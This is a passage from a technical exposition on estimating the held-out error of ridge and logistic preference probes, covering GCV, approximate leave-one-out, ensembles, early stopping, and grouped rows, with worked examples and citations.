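Later theorems differ mainly in their assumptions. In *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (2026), the gap is of order 1/√n throughout a range of penalties, and so is the extra error from using the penalty that minimises GCV. Quadrupling the number of pairs would halve both. Shinkyu allows the true relation to be slightly nonlinear and the penalty to be zero or negative, but assumes that the eigenvalues of Σ stay within fixed positive bounds. The spectra that Wei and colleagues measured decay roughly as a power law, which does not fit that assumption well.

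Shinkyu also assumes that the noise is independent of the features. Labels of ±1 violate this assumption because close comparisons have less predictable outcomes than lopsided ones. An earlier theorem by Patil and co-workers, which Shinkyu discusses, does not assume a particular model of the labels. It requires only that they have a bounded moment of order slightly above four, which labels of ±1 do.

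### The test on image networks

Theory alone cannot settle whether real network features behave like random matrices, so Wei and colleagues tested this with ResNets, a family of convolutional image classifiers. They described each image by the derivatives of the network's output with respect to all of its parameters. These derivatives, which far outnumber the training images, define the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). The researchers then fitted ridge regressions for many training-set sizes and penalties and compared the GCV estimates with the measured squared error on new images.

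More than 90% of the GCV estimates were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. The agreement was almost perfect when λ (in the summed convention) was large and slightly worse when it was small, as the bound suggests. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the true error across training-set sizes and penalties.

| Dataset and network | GCV | Eigenvalues only | Weight norm |
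|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The weight norm is the length of the fitted w divided by √n, a quantity that appears in many theoretical bounds on held-out error. On every dataset it rose as the error fell, because the probe fitted finer detail as the number of images grew, and its weights grew faster than √n. The eigenvalue measure uses the spectrum of the features plus two constants. The researchers fitted these constants to the true errors to give the measure the best possible chance, but it still did worse than GCV on all five datasets.

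A high correlation is easier to get over such a wide range of sizes and penalties, because the true error varies a great deal. A 9% error in the estimate would be too large to separate two probes whose squared errors differ by 2%. Choosing a penalty requires less accuracy, because a bias that is similar at neighbouring penalties does not change which one has the lowest estimated error. The researchers also report that GCV was accurate near the penalty with the lowest true error.

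GCV also predicted the benefit of more data. With the best penalty at each size, the true error on CIFAR-100 fell as n^(−0.124), so doubling the training set reduced it by about 8%. GCV gave the same exponent. On Fashion-MNIST, GCV gave an exponent of 0.192 when the true one was 0.166, so it predicted a 12% reduction per doubling when the actual reduction was 11%. A developer deciding whether to buy more labels could run the same calculation on random subsets of the pairs already collected.

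The results are also evidence against choosing a representation by its effective degrees of freedom. Pretrained networks had more slowly decaying eigenvalues than untrained ones, and hence more effective dimensions, yet they generalised better. The labels depended mostly on the directions in which the pretrained features varied most, which makes a function easier to learn from few examples. GCV takes this alignment into account through the residuals, whereas the degrees of freedom are calculated without the labels.

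### Language-model activations and preference labels

All of these tests used image features, class labels and squared loss. No published study appears to have compared GCV with measured error on language-model activations or preference labels, even since 2025.

The closest recent work either uses other features or measures something other than GCV's accuracy. In *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) trained networks to minimise KARE, an estimator they describe as closely related to GCV. For kernel ridge regression, the two formulas are identical once the penalty cancels. On simulated data, handwritten digits, particle-physics events and a collection of small tabular datasets, ridge regression on the resulting kernels had lower test error than the same networks trained normally. This is good evidence that lowering GCV tends to lower true error, but weaker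 evidence about whether the final GCV value was accurate, because minimising an estimate over thousands of parameters can push it below the true error. *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) compares GCV with a theoretical prediction of test error on synthetic data from simulated quantum circuits.

Work on language models has used tools other than generalised cross-validation. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a tangent kernel on only 32 examples before fine-tuning. The kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, was inversely related to accuracy after fine-tuning. The condition number can help rank configurations, but it does not estimate an error rate. *Excess Separability* (2026) fits ridge probes with ±1 labels to a language model's internal activations, which is almost the setting of a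 preference probe, and evaluates them with K-fold cross-validation.

It is reasonable to expect GCV to work on preference probes too, because the theory covers label noise and does not require the features to come from images. The main risks are a few difference vectors much longer than the rest, which make the leverages uneven, and pairs that share a prompt or an annotator, which break the assumption of independent rows. A developer can check for the first by computing GCV and leave-one-out from the same factorisation. A large gap between the two means that the leverages are too uneven for GCV. The developer can also test GCV with little compute by fitting the probe to half of the prompts, computing GCV at each penalty, and comparing the curve with the squared error on the other half.

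### Early-stopped gradient descent

Many developers regularise a probe by stopping gradient descent early instead of adding a penalty. If the loss is squared error and training starts at w = 0, the fitted values after k steps are still linear in the labels, so they have leverages and effective degrees of freedom. These can be put into the GCV formula, but the resulting estimate of held-out error may not be accurate.

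For the three pairs worked by hand, one gradient step of size 1/15 on the summed loss gives w = 12/15 = 0.8, which is exactly the ridge solution with λ = 1. The leverages are also the same, so GCV is again 0.534 and the leave-one-out formula again gives 0.988. But repeating the step without the third pair gives w = 3/15 = 0.2, whereas the ridge refit gave 0.5. The third pair's residual is then 2.4 instead of 1.5, and the true leave-one-out error over the three pairs is 1.98, compared with the formula's 0.988.

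The formula fails because Rifkin and Lippert's argument for it no longer holds. If a removed pair is put back with its left-out prediction as its label, its loss is zero at the final weights from training without it, but not at the earlier steps of gradient descent. Including the pair therefore changes the path of gradient descent and the final weights.

Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) prove in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* that GCV is inconsistent for early-stopped gradient descent, so its error does not vanish as n and d grow together. The result holds at almost every stopping time, even with independent Gaussian features and a truly linear relation. In their simulation with 3,000 rows and 6,000 features, GCV moved far from the true error. After enough steps, only the slowest direction to converge still has a noticeable residual, and the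 GCV ratio then tends to n times the squared component of y in that direction, which is on average at least n times the noise variance.

Actual leave-one-out refits, each run for the same number of steps, remain consistent along the whole path under mild assumptions about the features and noise. Patil and colleagues also derive a shortcut that reproduces those refits exactly with less computation. *Generalization Error Estimation for Primal–Dual Algorithms in Non-Smooth Regression*, from August 2026, addresses the same question for the individual iterates of other optimisers. For a linear probe with squared loss, though, the simplest remedy is to add a ridge penalty and solve the problem fully, so that the ordinary formulas apply.

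### Ensembles

Averaging several probes, each fitted to a different random subset of the pairs, often reduces error. The obvious extension of GCV takes the training error of the averaged prediction and divides it by the usual GCV factor, computed from the probes' average degrees of freedom. *Corrected generalized cross-validation for finite ensembles of penalized estimators* (Bellec, Du and colleagues, 2024) proves that this estimate is inconsistent for any finite ensemble of two or more probes. For ridge, the estimate is consistent with a single probe and becomes consistent again as the number of probes goes to infinity.

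The squared error of an average of M probes expands into M² products of two probe errors. In M of these products both errors come from the same probe, and in the rest they come from two probes trained on partly overlapping pairs. The two kinds need different corrections, so no single divisor works for both. Same-probe products are only 1/M of all the products, so the problem disappears in very large ensembles.

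Bellec and colleagues add a correction computed from each probe's training error and degrees of freedom, which requires no refitting or held-out pairs. For ridge ensembles, the corrected estimate is consistent even if the true relation is not linear. A developer who averages five or ten probes should use the corrected estimate or keep a test set.

### Heavy-tailed features

Most proofs for GCV assume independent rows whose features rarely take extreme values. *ROTI-GCV* (Luo, Li and Sur, 2024) studies what happens when these assumptions fail. Its examples include rows from a multivariate t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is equivalent to multiplying each Gaussian row by its own random factor. A few rows then have very large norms and high leverage, like the third pair in the small example.

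Luo and colleagues describe both GCV and leave-one-out as inconsistent for heavy-tailed or dependent rows, but leave-one-out fails differently in the two cases. If the rows are independent, each left-out row is a fresh draw, so the leave-one-out error is correct on average for a probe trained on n − 1 pairs, although a few long rows can dominate the average and make it noisy. Dependence between rows also biases the estimate. In simulations with 1,000 strongly dependent rows and 1,000 features, both GCV and leave-one-out were far from the true error, but the penalties λ they selected were still reasonably good.

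Their replacement, ROTI-GCV, assumes that the true relation is linear and that the distribution of the features looks the same after any rotation of feature space. The training error at each penalty is then approximately a known combination of two unknowns, the strength of the signal and the variance of the noise. The method has three steps:

1. Fit the probe at a grid of penalties and record the training errors.
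2. Estimate the two unknowns from these errors by least squares.
3. Insert them into a formula for the error on new data.

The rotation assumption is a poor match for neural features. It rules out any systematic alignment between the true weights and the main directions of variation, but Wei and colleagues found that such alignment explains the advantage of pretrained networks. Luo and colleagues offer an extended version that allows a fixed number of aligned directions, but the user has to identify them. They tested their methods on simulated features and on stock returns with simulated labels, so their accuracy on a probe is unknown. For now, a developer with heavy-tailed activations would do better to rescale each difference vector to a common length, which needs no information from the other rows, and use leave-one-out. Rescaling changes the probe, because a long difference vector no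 longer produces a large margin, so the developer would also need to check its effect on accuracy.

### Why K-fold is biased when d is comparable to n

K-fold cross-validation does not use leverages, so it also works for early-stopped probes and ensembles. With few features and many pairs, the bias from fitting on slightly fewer pairs is negligible. When the number of features d grows in proportion to the number of pairs n, the error depends on d/n. Leaving out a tenth of the pairs always changes that ratio by the same amount, so the bias does not disappear as the dataset grows.

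Without a penalty, k-fold cross-validation can greatly overestimate the error because it trains on fewer pairs. Suppose there are 5,000 pairs, 4,000 Gaussian features and noise of variance s². Least squares fitted to all the pairs has an error of 5s² on new pairs. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 4,500 pairs, which raises the error to 9s². Five-fold trains on 4,000 pairs, the same as the number of features, and the expected error is infinite.

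A good penalty removes most of the bias. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with unit variance and ‖β‖² equals the noise variance, so a probe that always predicts zero has an error of 2s². The best penalty is λ = 4,000 for all three training-set sizes. Solving the equation for κ gives errors of 1.55s² with 5,000 pairs, 1.58s² with 4,500 and 1.62s² with 4,000. Ten-fold cross-validation therefore overstates the error by about 2% and five-fold by about 4%.

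## Approximate leave-one-out for the Bradley–Terry loss

Finding a logistic probe's exact margin on a left-out pair requires refitting the probe without that pair, because the fitted margins are not linear in the labels and removing one pair changes the curvature of every other pair's loss. But removing one pair out of thousands usually moves the weights very little, so one Newton step from the full fit lands close to the refitted weights. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trace the idea to a 1981 paper by Pregibon on diagnostics for logistic regression.

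### One Newton step from the full fit

As before, z points from the rejected option to the preferred one, and the margin is m = wᵀz. Write p = σ(m) for the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. The loss ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) has derivatives

ℓ′ = −(1 − p) and ℓ″ = p(1 − p).

The slope ℓ′ is close to −1 for a badly misranked pair and close to 0 for a pair with a large positive margin. The curvature ℓ″ is 0.25 at a margin of zero and shrinks in both directions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective, is

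A = Σ ℓ″ⱼ zⱼzⱼᵀ + λI.

The Hessian of the penalized loss replaces ZᵀZ + λI in the ridge formulas, with each pair weighted by its curvature, p(1 − p). Without the penalty, the Hessian is the Fisher information. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use the Fisher information in *Reviving The Classics* to choose which pairs to send to annotators. A pair adds most to it when its difference vector is long and p is near one half.

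The derivation has four steps:

1. At the full fit, the gradient of the objective is zero. Removing pair i takes ℓ′ᵢzᵢ out of the gradient, which leaves −ℓ′ᵢzᵢ.
2. Removing the pair also changes the Hessian to A − ℓ″ᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ.
3. A Newton step subtracts the inverse Hessian times the gradient, so w₋ᵢ ≈ w + ℓ′ᵢ(A − ℓ″ᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ)⁻¹zᵢ.
4. With aᵢ = zᵢᵀA⁻¹zᵢ, the Sherman–Morrison formula turns (A − ℓ″ᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ)⁻¹zᵢ into A⁻¹zᵢ/(1 − ℓ″ᵢaᵢ).

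Multiplying by zᵢᵀ and dropping the subscripts gives

left-out margin ≈ m + ℓ′a/(1 − ℓ″a).

The estimate of held-out log loss is the average of ℓ over these n margins. Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018) derive the formula for any twice-differentiable loss and penalty in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out*. For half the squared error, ℓ″ is 1, ℓ′ is minus the residual and a is the leverage, so the formula reduces to the exact ridge identity. For the logistic loss, the leverage is ℓ″a, which is also at least 0 and below 1.

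All of the step's error comes from changes in the curvature of the remaining pairs' losses between the full fit and the refit, so the step would be exact if those losses were quadratic. The shape of the removed pair's loss doesn't affect the error, because once step 2 has subtracted its curvature, only its slope at the full fit matters.

The same formula can also be derived from the way much statistical software fits logistic regression, which is to solve a series of weighted least-squares problems. Applying the ridge identity to the last of these problems gives the Newton margins. The R package *cv* offers this approximation for models without a penalty. Fox and Monette, in *Computational and technical notes on cross-validating regression models*, call it very good in their limited experience, but the package refits by default.

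Both routes assume that the optimiser has converged. If it stopped early, the gradient at w is not zero and step 1 is wrong.

### One pair worked by hand

Take a pair with a training margin of 0.5 and a = 1.5. Then p = 0.622, ℓ′ = −0.378 and ℓ″ = 0.235, so the leverage is 0.235 × 1.5 = 0.353. The left-out margin is

0.5 − 0.378 × 1.5/(1 − 0.353) = 0.5 − 0.875 = −0.37.

The pair's log loss rises from 0.47 in training to 0.90 when the pair is left out. The probe ranks the pair correctly in training, but the pair counts as an error in the leave-one-out accuracy. At this training margin, the leave-one-out margin becomes negative once a exceeds 1.01.

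The approximation is easy to check against a real refit on a small case. Suppose three pairs each have a single feature difference, z = 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty is λ = 1. The third pair has a training margin of 2.52. The Newton formula gives it a left-out margin of 2.13, and refitting on the first two pairs gives 2.14.

### The influence-function version

An influence function answers a slightly different question, namely how fast the weights move as one pair begins to lose its weight in the objective. If pair i has weight 1 − ε, the optimum satisfies

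Σ ℓ′ⱼzⱼ + λw − εℓ′ᵢzᵢ = 0.

Differentiating at ε = 0 gives A(dw/dε) = ℓ′ᵢzᵢ, so the weights start to move at the rate ℓ′ᵢA⁻¹zᵢ. Extrapolating this rate in a straight line to ε = 1, where the pair is gone, gives

left-out margin ≈ m + ℓ′a.

Statisticians also call this the infinitesimal jackknife. It omits the division by 1 − ℓ″a because it removes the pair's slope from the objective but leaves the pair's curvature in the Hessian. For the example pair above, it gives a margin of 0.5 − 0.566 = −0.07 and a log loss of 0.73, compared with 0.90 from the Newton step. If a were 1.2, the two methods would give margins of opposite signs, so only one would count the left-out pair as correctly ranked.

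The ratio of the two corrections is 1/(1 − leverage). They differ by about 1% at a leverage of 0.01, by about 54% at 0.35, and by a factor of ten at 0.9. If the number of features d is fixed, the average leverage goes to zero as the number of pairs n grows. If d grows along with n, the average leverage generally does not go to zero, so the two corrections remain different.

With more features than pairs, the influence version can fail completely. Suppose all difference vectors have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal, and λ = 0.01. Every pair then has a training margin of 3.36, but the true left-out margin is 0, as with a ridge probe on orthogonal pairs. The Newton formula gives exactly 0 because, once a pair is left out, only the quadratic penalty remains in that direction. The influence version gives 2.57, so its estimated accuracy would be 100% for a probe that does no better than chance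 on new pairs.

For a linear probe, the influence version saves no computation, since both versions need the same a. It is useful for models such as deep networks, where removing one example changes the Hessian by more than a rank-one matrix and the Newton step would need a new matrix inversion for every example. Stephenson and Broderick (2020), in *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees*, also found the Newton version more accurate in their leave-one-out experiments on generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression.

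### Separable pairs and small penalties

A preference head with at least as many features as training pairs can usually rank every pair correctly. Statisticians call such data separable, and the logistic loss has no minimum on them without a penalty. A small penalty of strength λ gives the loss a minimum, but the margins at that minimum are large and grow roughly as log(1/λ) as λ shrinks.

The loss has almost no curvature at large margins. ℓ″ is 0.045 at a margin of 3, 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. If removing a pair shifts another pair's margin by a few units, that pair's curvature can change by a factor of ten or more, but the Newton step uses only the curvature from before the removal.

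An example with two pairs and a single feature shows how bad this can get. Suppose z is 1 for the first pair and 3 for the second, and we leave out the first pair.

| Penalty λ | Training margin | Refit | Newton step | Influence version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 1.09 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 2.38 | 0.01 | 4.40 |

At λ = 0.001, the second pair has a margin of 15.7 in the full fit and a curvature of about 0.00000015. It therefore has almost no effect on the Newton step, which shrinks the weight nearly to zero. In a real refit, the second pair's slope and curvature grow as the weight shrinks, and the weight settles at 2.38. The true left-out loss is 0.09, but the Newton step gives 0.69. The influence version underestimates the loss. It was slightly more accurate than the Newton step at the two larger penalties, but only because its two errors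 cancelled. Leaving the removed pair's curvature in the Hessian makes the step too short, while ignoring the growth in the other pair's curvature makes it too long.

With thousands of pairs, removing one usually matters less than it does here. The best penalty for log loss also tends to lie outside the region where the approximation is bad. If the features predict the judge's choices at most 70% of the time, a calibrated margin is about 0.85, and a probe with typical margins of 10 on new pairs would have a very high log loss. The risk is greatest for the smallest penalties in a grid, where a bad approximation could make a poor penalty look good.

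A developer can test for this by choosing 50 pairs at random, refitting exactly without each one at the smallest penalty under consideration, and comparing each left-out pair's margin with the one the formula gives. Stephenson and Broderick tried using a random subset of exact refits to estimate the held-out error itself and found the estimates far too variable. Comparing margins is much less noisy because both margins belong to the same pair, so the pair's difficulty cancels.

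### What the theorems guarantee

Such formulas for ridge logistic regression date back to at least 1992, but for decades nobody knew how well they worked when d is comparable to n. Rahnama Rad and Maleki proved that the gap between approximate and exact leave-one-out goes to zero as n and d grow together, even if d exceeds n. Their result requires a smooth loss and penalty, but it doesn't require the true weights to be sparse (mostly zero). *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error* (Rahnama Rad, Zhou and Maleki, 2020) gives the rate as 1/n, up to powers of log n.

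They also show that the expected squared difference between the exact leave-one-out estimate and the fitted model's error on new data is at most a constant divided by n, so the typical difference is of order 1/√n. For large n, the Newton approximation therefore adds little to the uncertainty of exact leave-one-out. Their result covers ridge logistic regression with Gaussian features, but the constant contains a term proportional to 1/ν², where ν is a lower bound on the curvature of the objective. When there are more features than pairs, only the penalty provides curvature in some directions, so the bound can grow as 1/λ² as λ shrinks.

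The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the features. These theorems assume that each feature has a variance of about 1/d, so difference vectors have a length of about 1 and the best λ is of order 1. If a developer standardises 4,096 features to unit variance, λ = 1 is equivalent to a penalty of 1/4,096 in the theorems. A grid from 0.1 to 10 on standardised activations therefore covers only very small penalties, where the guarantees are weakest. The theorem on exact leave-one-out also requires that no direction have much more than the average variance. The power-law spectra that Wei and colleagues measured do not fit that assumption well.

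Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020), in *Approximate Cross-validation*, prove a stronger rate under different conditions. The objective must have a minimum amount of curvature, the gradients of the individual losses must not be too large on average, and the Hessian must not change too abruptly. The gap between approximate and exact cross-validation is then at most a constant divided by n². The constant is the same for every penalty in the range, which matters for choosing λ. Under roughly the same conditions, choosing λ by the approximate curve instead of the exact one changes the final weights by order 1/n, which is small compared with the sampling noise. The influence version has the same 1/n² rate. Ridge logistic regression satisfies the conditions, but unpenalised logistic regression does so only if the weights stay within a bounded region, which they don't when the data are separable.

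That theorem is weaker for wide preference heads than its rate suggests. Wilson and colleagues average the loss, so a summed penalty of λ becomes λ/n in their objective. If the number of features d exceeds n, the penalty provides the only curvature in some directions. When λ stays fixed as n grows, the minimum curvature therefore falls as 1/n. The bound divides by at least the square of the curvature, so the n² advantage disappears. The fast rate applies when d is fixed or λ grows in proportion to n.

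### Why one paper reports that accuracy deteriorates

Stephenson and Broderick report that the accuracy of these approximations "dramatically deteriorates in high dimensions", which seems to contradict Rahnama Rad and Maleki. Stephenson and Broderick fitted ridge logistic regression to simulated logistic data in which only two features mattered, with n from 500 to 5,000. The model had two features in one series of fits and n/10 in the other. The percentage error relative to exact leave-one-out was much larger with n/10 features, for both the Newton and the influence versions.

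Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Rahnama Rad and Maleki ask whether the gap vanishes as n grows with d/n fixed, whereas Stephenson and Broderick ask whether it is larger than in a two-feature problem. Both can be true. If the constants are equal, a gap that shrinks as 1/n is 5,000 times larger at n = 5,000 than one that shrinks as 1/n², but it may still be far smaller than the sampling error of leave-one-out. A developer who wants to know a probe's error to within a percentage point doesn't need the accuracy of the two-feature case.

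They judge all but one of the remedies they tested for high dimensions to be unusable. The rejected remedies include solving the linear systems with a randomised algorithm, which could make the approximation an order of magnitude less accurate, and smoothing a lasso penalty so that the Newton formula applies. They recommend using a lasso penalty and restricting the formula to the features with nonzero weights.

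That helps only if few features matter. A ridge probe on a hidden state normally gives every dimension some weight, so it has no small set of features to restrict to. For such a probe, the Newton formula is still the best low-compute option, and exact refits on a sample of pairs can serve as a safeguard.

### From log loss to pairwise accuracy

The theorem of Rahnama Rad and colleagues on leave-one-out error requires a twice-differentiable evaluation loss. It does not cover pairwise accuracy, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a margin of zero. A tiny error in the margin of one left-out pair can therefore change the number of correctly ranked pairs by one.

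If every approximate margin is within ε of the exact one, the two can rank a pair differently only when the approximate margin lies between −ε and ε, so the fraction of pairs in that range bounds the error in the accuracy estimate. Suppose the sample of exact refits suggests that errors rarely exceed 0.05, and 2% of the approximate left-out margins lie within 0.05 of zero. The accuracy estimate is then probably within two percentage points of exact leave-one-out, and usually much closer, because most of those margins will have the same sign in both calculations and some of the sign changes will cancel.

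The accuracy estimate can also be right when errors in the margins make the log loss estimate badly wrong, because accuracy depends only on each margin's sign. In the two-pair example at λ = 0.001, the Newton margin was off by more than 2 but still (barely) had the right sign.

### Penalties with a kink at zero

To make a probe use only a few features, one can replace the squared norm with the lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty sets many weights exactly to zero. But the absolute value has no second derivative at zero, so the Newton step is undefined for those weights.

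The standard workaround assumes that weights at zero stay at zero when a pair is left out. The formula then applies only to the active features, with Z reduced to their columns. *Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach to other penalties and to the hinge loss of support vector machines, which also has a kink. Wang, Zhou and colleagues smooth the hinge's kink, apply the usual formula and take the limit as the smoothing goes to zero. In a lasso regression with 5,000 rows and 4,000 features, their estimate followed the true error closely, while five-fold cross-validation was biased. The same group's longer paper, *Approximate Leave-One-Out for High-Dimensional Non-Differentiable Learning Problems*, adds formulas for models with an intercept.

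The assumption that removing a row leaves the same coefficients at zero is usually false. In *Approximate Leave-one-out Cross Validation for Regression with ℓ1 Regularizers*, Auddy, Zou and colleagues (2023) fitted an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, to 500 simulated rows with 1,000 features. Removing one row changed the set of active features in most cases. But in larger simulations, the number of changes grew only about as fast as the square root of the number of features, so the share of features affected went to zero. They proved that this makes the approximation consistent for the elastic net. Stephenson and Broderick had proved that the active set stays the same with high probability, but according to Auddy and colleagues, their analysis lets the signal grow without limit relative to the noise. Preference labels are far too noisy to fit that setting.

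Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions*, calculate that the 2023 result bounds the gap by about n^(−1/24), so halving the bound would take nearly 17 million times as many pairs. Their theorem, from October 2026, improves the bound to 1/√n, apart from powers of log n, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. This bound is of the same order as the error of exact leave-one-out.

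The new theorem covers the logistic loss and penalties that switch whole groups of features on or off. It assumes Gaussian features, n and d of similar size, and a ridge term whose strength stays above a fixed positive value, so it does not cover a pure lasso. It bounds only the error from holding the inactive features at zero. The Newton step adds a separate error, for which Lin and colleagues rely on the earlier analysis by Rahnama Rad and Maleki.

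Wilson and colleagues use a proximal Newton step, which replaces the loss with its quadratic approximation but keeps the penalty exact. Weights can then become zero or nonzero when a pair is left out, so the method doesn't need to assume that the zeros stay fixed. It requires solving a small lasso problem for every pair instead of evaluating a closed formula.

### Time and memory at 4,096 features

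For n = 5,000 pairs and d = 4,096 features, forming the Hessian takes about nd² operations, or 8.4 × 10¹⁰, leaving out constant factors. Factorising it takes d³, or 6.9 × 10¹⁰, and computing a for every pair takes another nd². The total is 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations, or two to three seconds on a processor that sustains 10¹¹ operations per second. If the probe was fitted with Newton's method, the last iteration has already formed and factorised the Hessian.

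Exact leave-one-out is far slower. If each refit starts from the full solution and needs three Newton iterations, the 5,000 refits for each penalty take more than six hours on the same processor. Checking 50 pairs with exact refits takes about four minutes.

The curvatures ℓ″ depend on the fitted weights, so changing λ changes the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Each penalty therefore needs its own fit and factorisation, whereas ridge can use a single eigendecomposition for the whole grid. For 20 penalties, the leave-one-out part takes about 50 seconds in total.

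In double precision, the Hessian takes 134 megabytes and the difference vectors take 164 megabytes. With 50,000 pairs, the vectors need 1.6 gigabytes, but the Hessian stays the same size and the program can read the vectors in blocks. When there are fewer pairs than features, the leverages can be computed from a smaller n × n matrix, K = S^(1/2)ZZᵀS^(1/2), where S is the diagonal matrix of curvatures. The leverages are the diagonal entries of K(K + λI)⁻¹, and a is the leverage divided by ℓ″. For 2,000 pairs, K takes 32 megabytes and each factorisation takes 8 × 10⁹ operations. A lasso probe with 200 active features needs only a 200 × 200 Hessian.

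In single precision, p rounds to exactly 1 at margins above about 17, so code that computes 1 − p by subtraction returns zero for both ℓ′ and ℓ″. Computing 1 − p as σ(−m) avoids this. Wang and colleagues write the correction as ℓ′a/(1 − ℓ″a), which is also safer than the equivalent form in Rahnama Rad and Maleki, which divides by ℓ″.

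## Pairs that share prompts, replies or annotators

A leave-one-out error estimates the error on a new comparison only if the left-out row is as unrelated to the remaining training rows as a new comparison would be. Preference datasets often break this condition. Two rows may share a pair, reply, prompt or annotator, and the one still in the training set then contains information about the one left out. The remedy is to leave out all related rows together. For a linear probe, this takes little more computation than leaving out one row.

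### How rows come to depend on each other

A pair is most closely linked to its mirrored copy, which some developers add to the data, as in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. Training a probe on either row in effect trains it on both.

Several pairs can also come from one ranked set of replies. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses HelpSteer, a public dataset with four rated replies to each prompt, which yield up to six pairs. If A, B and C are replies to one prompt, the difference vector for A and C is the sum of those for A and B and for B and C. A linear probe's margins add up in the same way. If the judge ranked A above B and B above C, and the probe fits both pairs with positive margins, it must also rank A above C, so leaving out only that third pair doesn't test the probe.

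Pairs with the same prompt but different replies share less. Subtracting one reply's feature vector from the other's removes features of the prompt alone, but only if the prompt contributes equally to both vectors. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* averages features over at most the last 384 tokens of a conversation. The averaged inputs can differ in length, so the prompt's contribution does not cancel exactly. The judge may also have wanted something particular on that prompt, such as a short answer, which affects every pair with that prompt.

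Annotators differ in taste. Suppose annotator a weighs the features by w + uₐ, where uₐ is the deviation from the average annotator. Each of that person's labels then contains a term zᵀuₐ, with variance τ² across annotators. With ten annotators who each judged many similar pairs, the probe learns w plus the average of the ten deviations. The squared error due to taste is then 0.9τ² on new pairs from the same ten people, which is what random folds estimate, and 1.1τ² on pairs from somebody new.

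In the last case, the labels are estimates. If a developer fits one utility per item to a set of choices, a single choice of A over B raises A's utility and lowers B's. A mistake in that choice therefore causes errors of opposite sign in the two labels.

### Mirrored rows in the three-pair example

The three pairs worked by hand earlier had z = 1, 2, 3 and y = 1, 1, 3. Adding the mirrored rows (−1, −1), (−2, −1) and (−3, −3) and keeping λ = 1 gives A = 28 + 1 = 29 and w = 24/29 = 0.828. Each row has leverage z²/29. The mirrored rows have the same errors with the signs reversed, so the table lists only the originals.

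| z | Training residual | One row left out | Both copies left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.172 | 0.179 | 0.185 |
| 2 | −0.655 | −0.760 | −0.905 |
| 3 | 0.517 | 0.750 | 1.364 |
| Mean squared error | 0.242 | 0.391 | 0.904 |

Leaving out one row at a time gives less than half the correct error, because the row's mirrored copy stays in the training data and shifts the fit towards the left-out label. The correct error is 0.904, which differs from the 0.988 for the three original pairs only because doubling the rows halves the effect of the penalty. With λ = 2 on the six rows, leaving out both copies together gives 0.988 again.

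The distortion is worse when there are more features than pairs. Suppose the difference vectors of different pairs are orthogonal, so that no pair helps to predict another. Leaving out both copies of a pair gives a prediction of zero and an accuracy of 50%. Leaving out only one copy gives the prediction y‖z‖²/(‖z‖² + λ), which always has the correct sign, so the estimated accuracy is 100% even for random labels. The estimated squared error also falls towards zero as λ shrinks, so a search over penalties would choose the smallest one in the grid. The default mode of scikit-learn's RidgeCV leaves out single rows, so it has this fault on mirrored data.

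### The block formula

Rifkin and Lippert's argument for the single-row identity also works for a group of rows B. Let y_B be the labels of these rows, ŷ_B their fitted values and e_B = y_B − ŷ_B their residuals. H_BB is the part of the matrix H with rows and columns in B. Its diagonal entries are the leverages, and each other entry is the change in one row's fitted value when another row's label rises by one unit.

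1. Fit the probe without the group and call its predictions for the group p.
2. Put the group back with p as its labels. The weights do not change, because they already fit those labels with zero loss.
3. Changing the group's labels from y_B to p therefore moves its fitted values from ŷ_B to p. Fitted values are linear in the labels, so p − ŷ_B = H_BB(p − y_B).
4. Rearranging gives (I − H_BB)(y_B − p) = e_B, and hence

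left-out residuals = (I − H_BB)⁻¹e_B.

For a group of one row, this is the ordinary residual divided by one minus the leverage. For a mirrored pair, the divisor is one minus twice the leverage, which gives the last column of the table.

In a less symmetrical example, the second and third of the three original pairs share a prompt, and λ = 1. Then H_BB has the rows (4/15, 6/15) and (6/15, 9/15), and (I − H_BB)⁻¹ has the rows (3, 3) and (3, 5.5). Multiplying this inverse by the residuals −0.6 and 0.6 gives held-out residuals of 0 and 1.5. A refit on the first pair alone gives the same residuals, since it has w = 0.5 and predicts 1 and 1.5 for labels of 1 and 3. With the first pair as its own group, the mean squared error is 0.765, below the 0.988 from leaving out single rows. Grouping usually raises the estimate on related data, but it may not with only three rows.

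If there are more features than pairs, an equivalent form uses (G + λI)⁻¹, where G = ZZᵀ. The left-out residuals are the inverse of the block [(G + λI)⁻¹]_BB times the group's entries of (G + λI)⁻¹y. One eigendecomposition of G is still enough for every penalty in the grid. Computing the blocks takes about n²b operations per penalty for groups of b rows, instead of n² for single rows. If the probe has an unpenalised intercept and the developer centred the data, the developer has to add 1/n to every entry of H_BB.

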